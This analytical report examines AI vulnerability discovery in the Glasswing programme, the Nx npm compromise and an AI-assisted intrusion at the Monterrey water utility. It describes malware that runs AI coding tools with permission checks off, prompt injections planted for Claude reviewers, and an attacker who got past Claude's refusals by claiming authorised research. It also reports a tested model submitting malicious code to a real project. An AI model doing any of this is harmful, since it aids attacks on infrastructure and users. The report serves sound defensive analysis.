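The Anthropic (2026) dashboard of 2 November gives a higher figure. Of the 6,376 findings that the firms had reviewed, 6,009 (94.2%) were valid. The reviewed findings are only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. Valid findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix, for instance because nobody can normally reach the affected code.

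Claude's severity ratings have held up less well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The samples differ, so the model has not necessarily become worse. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use the software.

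The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show that a finding can be correct but unimportant. In May, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote up the first results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Of five supposedly confirmed flaws, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The search also missed many vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort later found 18 more, all of low or medium severity.

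Anthropic later sent curl 45 more reports. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, counts 34 that curl has published. The curl project decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 "identified problems", so most of the reports described real bugs, but few of those bugs mattered for security. He calls the problems theoretical because no user had run into them, and may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Curl's code has had more scrutiny than most, so a less carefully maintained project would probably get more serious findings.

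### From report to repair

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainer privately and waits before publishing the details. The usual limit is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, which gives users time to update. Anthropic follows this convention and keeps a public dashboard of totals and a public ledger with a line for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each line includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to check that the details haven't changed.

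The table shows figures from both records. The May totals come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The count of the first ledger entries comes from *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). The September number of reports is the sum of figures in Garrity's later count.

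| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Dashboard patches as a share of reports | 6% | 18% | 12% |

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, or 71%. A response doesn't mean that the maintainer accepts the finding, and Anthropic does not publish how many findings maintainers have accepted. The share of reports patched rose over the summer, then fell because reports more than doubled in two months while patches grew by half.

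Review caused most of the early delay. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report the whole backlog at its initial pace. The company has since sent many more reports without outside review, and by November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 sent. In October it opened a service for sending such reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company did this because it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Projects choose whether to join, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

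The reports now arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers patched about 100 of Anthropic's findings a month between September and November. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take more than three and a half years, although many will turn out not to need a patch.

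Many partners also have the models write patches. Anthropic says that business customers used its code reviewer to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those customers were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade outside volunteers to accept the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to fix six complex and serious vulnerabilities, and few of the patches succeeded. To succeed, a patch had to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which is worse than a slow patch if everyone then believes the problem is fixed. Six difficult cases don't represent ordinary bugs, and stronger models have appeared since.

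Funding for people has grown. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, almost nine times April's donations.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity, who has followed the programme since its launch, gives his view in the title of his latest count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger of 2 November lists 217 findings as fixed and 4,866 more as reported but not fixed, so 4.3% of the 5,083 reports have led to a recorded fix.

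This figure understates repairs. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never answered the report. Using that count raises the share to 12%. Garrity's complaint that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months also understates repairs, since the dashboard gained 208. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends, but the company could easily have made the two records agree.

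Both percentages also leave out everything that partners fix in their own products. Mozilla made 271 repairs in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's entire total. Many maintainers were also still within the usual 90 days, because more than half of the reports in the November count arrived after early September. Even if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 findings reported by September, the share patched would be only 27%. But a patch protects only those who install it, and neither record shows how many have.

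The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of its own other findings. They therefore show that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, and since many had already gone out as reports, they wasted maintainers' time. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic delays its reports. That does happen, but the evidence for it is the 18 findings he had earlier identified that maintainers had patched before Anthropic wrote to them.

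He also argues that the flaws have been little use to attackers. He has traced 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of only two that anyone has exploited. NCSC's figures for 2025 imply that attackers exploit roughly one vulnerability in a hundred, and at that rate they would have exploited four or five of the 442. Two is not far below that, and many of these flaws became public only recently. Attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the programme had got them fixed in time.

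His strongest point is that Anthropic finds candidate flaws by the thousand, while volunteers have to decide which ones matter. KIberblick agrees with this point, though it notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the argument. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, which has produced 120 findings in 15 projects. It checks each finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

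Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked Anthropic about the criticism but had received no answer by publication. The company had already addressed part of it in May, when it gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the programme was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason is now weaker, at least for the spring's reports. By giving the third, Anthropic concedes much of what Garrity says.

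### How a patch reveals the flaw

A finished patch creates a risk for everyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was, and systems without the update still have that flaw.

This used to take skilled people a long time. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

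In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues measured how much Anthropic's models shorten the delay (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). An N-day is a flaw that is already public, and an exploit here means a program that uses the flaw to take control, which is harder than making the software crash. The researchers gave the models recent patches for Firefox and the core of Windows, with their safeguards switched off.

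| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws it could exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the exploits | not published | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla puts its fixes in a public code repository before it releases them to users, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. Models already on general sale did worse. Opus 4.8, the best of them, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

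In its advice to customers, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely, or less likely than others, to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait are relying on a judgement about human attackers.

The tests covered one part of an attack. An intruder still has to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used the component that runs code on web pages, without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Even so, Xiao and colleagues have shown that the slowest and most specialised step now takes hours. The custom of withholding details for 45 days after a patch now protects users less, because a capable model can work out much of the detail from the patch.

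Glasswing also increases the number of patches. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing. Owners who test each update by hand have more to test and less time to do it, while those who install updates automatically will hardly notice.

### Why industrial equipment is more exposed

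Industrial plants are slow to update partly because it is hard to halt production. Xiao and colleagues also cite fixed maintenance periods and firmware (a device's built-in software) that only the manufacturer can change. Medical devices have similar constraints.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The maintainers have patched it, but if a plant's controller contains the library, the plant is not safe from the flaw until the manufacturer has built and tested new firmware with the repaired version and the plant's owner has found a time to install it.

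Suppose that a library's maintainers publish a patch in May, the controller's manufacturer releases new firmware in August, and the plant installs firmware only during its maintenance shutdown each April. The controller remains vulnerable for 11 months after the patch. Attackers who need two months to develop an exploit have nine months to use it, and attackers who need a day have almost all 11. An office computer that updates within two weeks would be patched before the slower attackers had an exploit, but would be exposed to the faster ones for nearly two weeks. Models that speed up exploit development therefore increase exposure proportionally more for the office than for the plant.

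For the plant, the lower cost matters more. When an exploit took an expert several weeks, few attackers would spend that time on an unusual controller. At a few thousand dollars or less, many more could afford to try, and the plant's long delay in patching gives them time for repeated attempts. Xiao and colleagues did not test industrial equipment, and an unfamiliar controller may be harder for a model than Windows. An owner who can't patch until April can still limit what an intruder could reach before then. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes safer default settings, a second login factor and thorough logs, because these help whether or not a particular patch has arrived.

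## The Nx package compromise: secrets, dependencies and build pipelines

Attackers can compromise a program without finding a flaw in its own code. Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, someone used a stolen key to publish malicious versions that, when installed, collected passwords and access keys from developers' computers. They also tried to use AI coding tools already on those computers to find sensitive files. The key came from Nx's build pipeline, which had a weakness that anyone could see in the project's public repository.

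### What a repository reveals

A repository usually lists the program's dependencies, often with exact version numbers. The list shows an attacker which known vulnerabilities may apply and which outside package would be worth taking over to reach the program's users. The repository also holds the files that control the build pipeline, which show what events start each automated task and which tasks use credentials.

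Credentials should be stored outside the code, but programmers sometimes paste in a password or access key (a "secret") for a quick test and forget it. Even if someone deletes it later, it remains in the repository's history. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub, the largest host of repositories, in 2025. Private repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% in a year to about 1.28 million, according to GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks.

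An electricity company that never writes code still depends on the security of its software suppliers. It may buy its billing and remote-support software from suppliers whose developers use hundreds of outside packages. If a developer's laptop holds a key to the server that sends updates to customers, anyone who steals the key could use that server to get into the electricity company's systems. The electricity company can't find this weakness by checking its own network or remove the key from the supplier's laptop.

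### How the attacker got the publishing key

According to the maintainers' official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the team added a workflow on 21 August to check the titles of proposed code changes. A workflow is a task that GitHub runs automatically when a certain event occurs. This one handled titles unsafely, so text from a stranger could run as a program. The British government later found the same kind of weakness in one of its own repositories during its code-search sessions.

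Within hours, someone pointed out the problem on social media. The team removed the workflow the next day as a precaution, but didn't see how it could expose any secrets, since it had access to none. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, explains that three settings combined to make the theft possible:

- The workflow ran with the repository's own permissions, even when an outsider had triggered it.
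- Those permissions included changing the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older ones such as Nx's kept the previous setting.
- A program could start the separate publishing workflow, which did have access to the key for npm, the registry where JavaScript developers download packages.

The team had removed the faulty workflow from the main branch, but older branches still contained it. On 24 August the attacker used one of them to reach the publishing key. A code scanner the team had switched on two days earlier had reported no critical problems. Nobody noticed the theft until the malicious packages appeared.

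### What the AI tools did

When a developer installed a malicious version, a script collected credentials and posted them in a new public repository under the developer's account. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it tried to run the tool with permission checks switched off and a prompt to list files likely to be valuable.

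*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that using AI tools to search for files worked in fewer than a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Other tools had no credit or were not set up properly. Many searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker reworded the request during the attack, and one version that described it as authorised security testing led to refusals.

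GitGuardian (2025) found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list, and suggested that refusals explained many of the failures. Wiz's breakdown implies that refusals caused perhaps a third of them, and ordinary technical problems much of the rest. The 20,000 files leaked through the AI search contained fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 distinct working secrets exposed in the whole attack, so the ordinary script exposed most of them. Coding tools have improved much since then, so the AI search's low yield is a poor guide to what a similar attack would find now.

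### Damage and containment

The two companies' counts differ, perhaps partly because GitHub was deleting the repositories while they counted.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, 26–27 August | over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with secrets |
| Distinct secrets exposed | over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories made public in the second wave | over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | about half | 33% |

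In the second wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to publish the private repositories of at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 still worked. A third wave exposed over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives a total of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories.

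A user reported the problem about two hours after the first malicious release, and a team member saw the report an hour and a half later. The registry removed the main packages about four hours after their release and revoked the publishing keys, but two minor packages stayed up until the next morning. GitHub took down the repositories containing the stolen data.

Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the first wave's repositories. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled the keys in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority hadn't known that the attack affected them.

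Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes what happened to one affected company. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub key. Intruders used the key to explore the company's repositories and obtained a service account's credentials. The company had configured its Amazon cloud to trust its build pipeline, so the service account gave them a role meant for installing software. That role could create other roles, and they used it to make themselves administrators. They gained full control less than 72 hours after the key was stolen, then copied files and destroyed production servers and databases. The company detected them after three days.

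### Counting the programs that depend on a package

Suppose that ten programs depend directly on a package, ten others depend on each of those, and ten more depend on each of these in turn. A malicious release of the package could affect 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 programs. If every program has *d* direct dependents, the total over *n* levels is

N = *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ.

Two more levels would bring the total to 111,110. Real totals are lower for the same *d*, because many programs depend on a package through several routes and this formula counts them once for each route. The set of affected programs is the exposure R(*s*) from the graph model, with the package as the starting point.

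An owner needs to know which of these programs are in its systems. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product and their versions, ideally including indirect dependencies. A water company might have 60 software products, each with a list of 400 components. It can combine the 24,000 entries into an index that shows which products contain any given package. If a package turns out to be malicious, the index might show that four products use it and one has the bad version. Without the lists, the company would have to write to all its suppliers and wait for replies. The company can also use the index to find widely shared packages before anything goes wrong. If 45 of the 60 products contain the same small package, the company should ask how well the package's maintainers protect it.

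An ordinary SBOM could easily have missed Nx, because a build tool runs on the developer's computer and often isn't part of the finished product. Nx Console, the editor add-on in Google Cloud's case, is even harder to track. It installed the newest version of Nx just to check the version number, so developers who didn't use Nx in any project could be infected by opening their editor. Owners therefore also need to ask suppliers which tools they build with.

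### Automated attacks on build pipelines in 2026

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for weak workflows and attacked at least seven. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for a company that sells pipeline security, gives both four and six as the number of targets where the account's code ran. The account made six attempts on one project over 18 hours, and only the last two succeeded.

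The damage depended mainly on what each pipeline was allowed to do. The attacker stole a powerful access key from Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner, and was using it 19 minutes after the workflow ran. The key let the attacker make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file in a marketplace for editor add-ons.

The monitoring company Datadog was better prepared. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that Datadog's AI reviewer raised an alert within a minute of the first malicious proposal. The attacker still got code to run on the second attempt, but could only add a harmless change on a side branch. Organisation-wide rules protected the main code and releases, and the workflow had no important secrets to steal.

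The attacker also planted instructions for Claude, which Datadog and another project use to sort or review contributions. Claude recognised all four attempts and did not follow them. Hamsen and colleagues advise also limiting the tools and secrets available to the model, because in Anthropic's own tests, an attacker with 100 tries had a 21.7% chance of success against Opus 4.6. Reviewers may also face attacks that nobody ordered. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a model AISI was testing in July submitted malicious code to a real project.

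Attacks on this scale don't require a language model. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, relays that an attacker tried to exploit the same kind of weakness as in the Nx case in 61 repositories in September, mostly within 43 minutes. Investigators found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. In November, attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to target 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of them. That is about 3%, but with automation the failed attempts take almost no effort.

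### Defences and their limits

Nx no longer keeps a permanent publishing key. The registry accepts a release only from the project's own pipeline, which proves its identity each time and receives a short-lived credential. A person must also approve each release with a second login factor. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but the victim Google Cloud described already used them to connect its pipeline to its cloud, and the intruders requested new ones. The role those credentials gave access to was too powerful. Google Cloud recommends that a role for installing software should not be able to create other roles.

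Signed releases include a record, called provenance, of which pipeline built them. The malicious Nx versions had none, so the maintainers knew they hadn't come from the official pipeline, but npm let people install them anyway. Nx itself now checks the record in some situations. A signature gives no protection if the installer ignores it or if an intruder controls the pipeline that signs. Extensions are also still a target. In May 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a breach of GitHub's internal repositories had come through a malicious Nx Console extension.

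*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) recommends giving workflows read-only permissions by default, requiring approval before an outsider's contribution can start a task, and using separate workflows for testing and publishing. These changes take little work, and read-only permissions would have blocked the attack path at Nx. Old branches need the same corrections as the main code.

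Secret scanning looks for text that resembles a password or key, ideally before the code leaves the developer's computer. It should also cover old versions, because attackers search them. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, describes an October campaign that searched the full history of repositories, including some inactive for a decade. When a scanner finds a key, the owner has to cancel it, because the key still works after the text is deleted.

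The malicious Nx release was online for four hours, so waiting a few days before installing new versions would have protected most developers. Delaying security patches is risky, however, because advanced models can turn them into working exploits within hours. An organisation could install security fixes at once and delay all other updates, but an attacker with a publishing key can label a malicious release as a security fix. An industrial plant that updates once a year is unlikely to install such a short-lived release, but suppliers who hold keys to its systems may update every day.

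## The Monterrey water utility: from the office network towards the control system

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the public water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude did much of the technical work, whereas the AI tools in the Nx attack had found far less than an ordinary script. Claude also identified a server that connected the offices to industrial equipment, without being asked to look for one. The attacker tried to get into that server and failed.

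The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the utility intrusion. Gambit counts nine victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organisations and the utility. Dragos found no link between the attacker and any group it follows, and the only clue to the attacker's identity in SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* is a consistent use of Spanish. Some later accounts get basic facts wrong. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026), for example, dates the break-in to late 2024 and names a group responsible, but Dragos contradicts both claims.

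### The recovered files and the two models

In late February, Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The files are good evidence of what the attacker tried with the models' help, but they probably overstate the AI's share of the work, because typing commands by hand leaves fewer files behind. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker broke into several of the victims manually.

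Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* reports Gambit's figures for the whole campaign, which suggest close human direction. More than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity. Gambit says the attacker took 195 million identities and tax records, but SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute deny the breach.

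Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, ran and corrected the attack tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 processed the stolen data and wrote 2,597 structured reports in Spanish on 305 internal servers. The attacker gave these reports to Claude to guide its next steps. This process was much like the agent loop, except that a person passed the results from one model to the other.

The main tool was a Python program of about 17,000 lines, all written by Claude. Its 49 modules used publicly known techniques for tasks such as collecting passwords, querying Active Directory and opening databases. Gambit describes a 17,550-line program that passed stolen data to GPT-4.1. This may be the same program.

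### From a survey to a login page

After breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Within hours, the model had found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. The same server had a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) platform, which is software that lets operators monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area, such as a city's pumping stations. Anyone on the internal network could open the platform's web page.

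Claude identified the server as a gateway to the utility's industrial side, rated it a valuable target because of its importance to critical infrastructure, and recommended giving it priority. It noticed that the page required only a single password. It studied the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others based on information about the utility. An automated program tried the list in two rounds. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the control system or seen any information from it.

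Dragos says that Claude found the gateway "independently". Nobody had mentioned industrial equipment, but the attacker had ordered a search for useful things, and picking out valuable machines was part of that job. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), the attacker seemed to be looking for data to steal until Claude found the gateway, and then told Claude to prepare an attack on it. Claude suggested the method, but the attacker decided to try it.

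### How a model can recognise industrial equipment

A survey of an office network usually collects each machine's name, the services it offers and the text on any page it displays. Most of this text is dull, but the login page of an industrial product normally shows the product's name, often with trade terms such as "tag" and "historian". A tag is a named measurement or setting, such as the pressure in a pipe, and a historian is a database that records such values over time. An intruder who usually steals tax records might overlook both words, but a language model was probably trained on thousands of manuals and forum posts that use them.

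With the product name, an attacker can then look up the public documentation. Manufacturers publish manuals so that customers' engineers can install the equipment, and these typically explain what the product connects to, how users log in and what the initial password is. Claude could use the vNode documentation to judge what the server was for and to guess how to get in, without needing secret knowledge or a flaw in the product.

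In the graph model, the exposure R(*s*) contains every machine an intruder can reach, but it doesn't show which of them matter. Suppose an intruder can reach 400 machines and needs 15 minutes to look up each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours, and many intruders would settle for the first database they recognised. An AI model can read all 400 descriptions in minutes and mark the few worth attention. The attack path to the gateway and the risk it posed existed before the model was used, but some intruders would never have noticed the path without a model.

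Utilities have therefore lost some protection they may not have known they had. Removing the product name from the login page would help only a little, since a model may recognise the layout or the machine's name. A utility can learn more by having a model survey the office network from an ordinary employee's account. If the model finds a route to the plant network, the two networks are not properly separated. The survey should stop at the boundary between them, because probing can disrupt old industrial equipment.

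Claude correctly identified the kind of product it had found, but nobody got past the login page, so we don't know how much an intruder could have done from there. Some gateways only pass measurements to the office, while others also let users send instructions to equipment. Dragos accurately describes the server as "OT-adjacent".

### What became faster and what became possible

Dragos estimates that Claude reduced tool development from days or weeks to hours. A program for controlling hijacked machines went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. When a tool failed, the attacker reported the problem and Claude corrected it, so an unfamiliar network caused less delay. These time savings are estimated from experience with human attackers, and nobody has repeated the intrusion without AI to measure the difference.

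| Task | Effect of the AI | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and correcting attack tools | Hours instead of days or weeks | Faster |
| Processing stolen data | Reports on 305 servers | Faster, and feasible for fewer people |
| Finding the industrial gateway | Found within hours, without a request | New for this attacker, but not for specialists |
| Guessing the password | A list based on manuals and local information | Faster, but unsuccessful |
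| Operating the water system | Never attempted | Unknown |

The third row is the most important. Specialists have long known how to find a gateway from an office network, but this attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied what was missing. The manual intrusions show that the attacker already knew how to break into office networks. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can help a competent hacker move into a new field than that it can turn anyone into a hacker.

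Even the claim about the gateway is somewhat uncertain, because a curious intruder might have opened the page, searched for the product's name and learned what it was in ten minutes. But the attacker would first have had to pick that page out of a great many others while working through several organisations' data, and the recovered files contain no sign of such interest before Claude's recommendation.

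### Does the case mark a larger change?

Dragos concludes that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but that they apply known techniques quickly and make operational technology more visible to intruders already in the office network. The company also says it has not seen autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure in its investigations. Dragos is less careful in its advertising. A page promoting its report says that "an AI autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems", without mentioning that a person gave the orders or that nobody reached a control system.

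Other experts see a larger change. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". Rahul Powar, head of the security company Red Sift, says in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that generative AI has lowered the barrier to entry "almost to zero".

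The Monterrey case doesn't support claims this strong. To interrupt a water supply, an intruder has to find the control system, get into it, and know which changes would cause harm before the operators could reverse them. The attacker failed at the login page, so the case doesn't show whether Claude could have supplied that knowledge. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes other attacks from the same period that show how much this knowledge matters. Attackers who understood industrial refrigeration made a cooling unit at an Israeli food plant fail and release its refrigerant. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water plants was crude and not ready for use.

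Models may since have gained some of this knowledge. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a September report that Claude helped to develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities. Dragos's statement that models offer nothing new for industrial systems was about the models and attackers of early 2026, and is probably out of date. By September, Dragos's *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026) called AI "the fastest shift yet" in threats to industrial systems.

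Even if Dragos is right about capabilities, making industrial systems more visible to attackers could cause a lot of harm because, as the company points out, far more attackers know office systems than industrial ones. Suppose that 1,000 groups break into utilities' office networks in a year, and that 20 of them know enough to look for the control system. If one in ten of these gets in, there are two intrusions into control systems. Now suppose that AI leads the other 980 to the control system too, but only one in a hundred gets in. That adds about ten intrusions, making six times as many in total, even though the techniques are the same and the newcomers are much worse at using them. These figures are invented, and many groups wouldn't want to attack a water supply even if they could, but the example shows how intrusions could increase without any new capability.

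WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, takes much the same view in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It says AI makes attacks easier without adding new methods "(yet)", lets more attackers target plants, and leaves utilities less time to respond. This seems to me the best interpretation of the Monterrey intrusion.

More such attackers appear to be at work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described an AI-assisted campaign that reached a transport organisation, Mexican ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers stole data, but Unit 42 does not mention any attempt on a control system. By November, experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said the barriers to attacking industrial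 systems had fallen dramatically. They also expected AI to help defenders protect equipment that has always been difficult to secure.

### What the AI companies did

At first, Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation, declined to make certain tools and objected to requests to delete logs. Gambit found that the attacker, who claimed to be doing authorised security research, got around the model's safeguards in about 40 minutes. Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign, but these refusals didn't stop it.

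Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic also said that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, had tools to disrupt this kind of misuse, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. A ban that follows two and a half months of intrusions is useful but late, and an attacker can open another account.

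OpenAI also banned the accounts involved. It told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models and used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise data. It called such analysis "inherently dual use" because security teams also need it after a break-in. But Gambit's Curtis Simpson says the model's reports included plans that specified which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use.

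VentureBeat sees the case as an example of a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. The comparison fits only partly, because Claude had no authority at the utility and used access that the attacker had stolen. The main difficulty is that Claude could not check the attacker's story, so an AI provider has to look for evidence of authorisation outside the conversation or restrict some of this work to customers it has checked.

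### Defences that would have mattered

The password was the defence that worked. Kaspersky ICS CERT takes the failed attempts as a sign of good password practice at the utility, which is reasonable, although the page may also have blocked repeated attempts. A list based on manuals and local information works only against predictable passwords, such as a factory default, which might be the first entry. A password of 12 randomly chosen lower-case letters has 26¹² possibilities, or about 95 million billion, so a million guesses would have about a one in 95 billion chance of including the right one.

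A single password was still too little protection for a machine in that position. A second login factor would have stopped an intruder who had guessed the password or found it in a stolen file. A buffer zone between the office and plant networks, as Stouffer and colleagues recommend, would have been better still, because it would have kept ordinary office computers from opening the page at all. Claude might still have learned from a document that the gateway existed, but it could not have attacked its login page.

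Dragos argues that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and should also monitor the traffic inside their plant networks. It sells monitoring products, so it has an interest in this advice, and prevention did keep the attacker out at Monterrey. But monitoring would have been the next defence if the password had been weaker. It would also have revealed an intruder who came in by another route, such as a supplier's remote connection.

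Defenders could have noticed the attack earlier, on the office network. The attacker surveyed many machines, collected credentials and then made two rounds of failed logins, all of which can trigger alerts. AI-assisted attackers may be easier to detect than experts. The attackers Unit 42 observed ran one numbered script after another as they tried to copy sensitive files, and this trial and error suggests they were relying on a model. They also left one of their own servers open to the internet.

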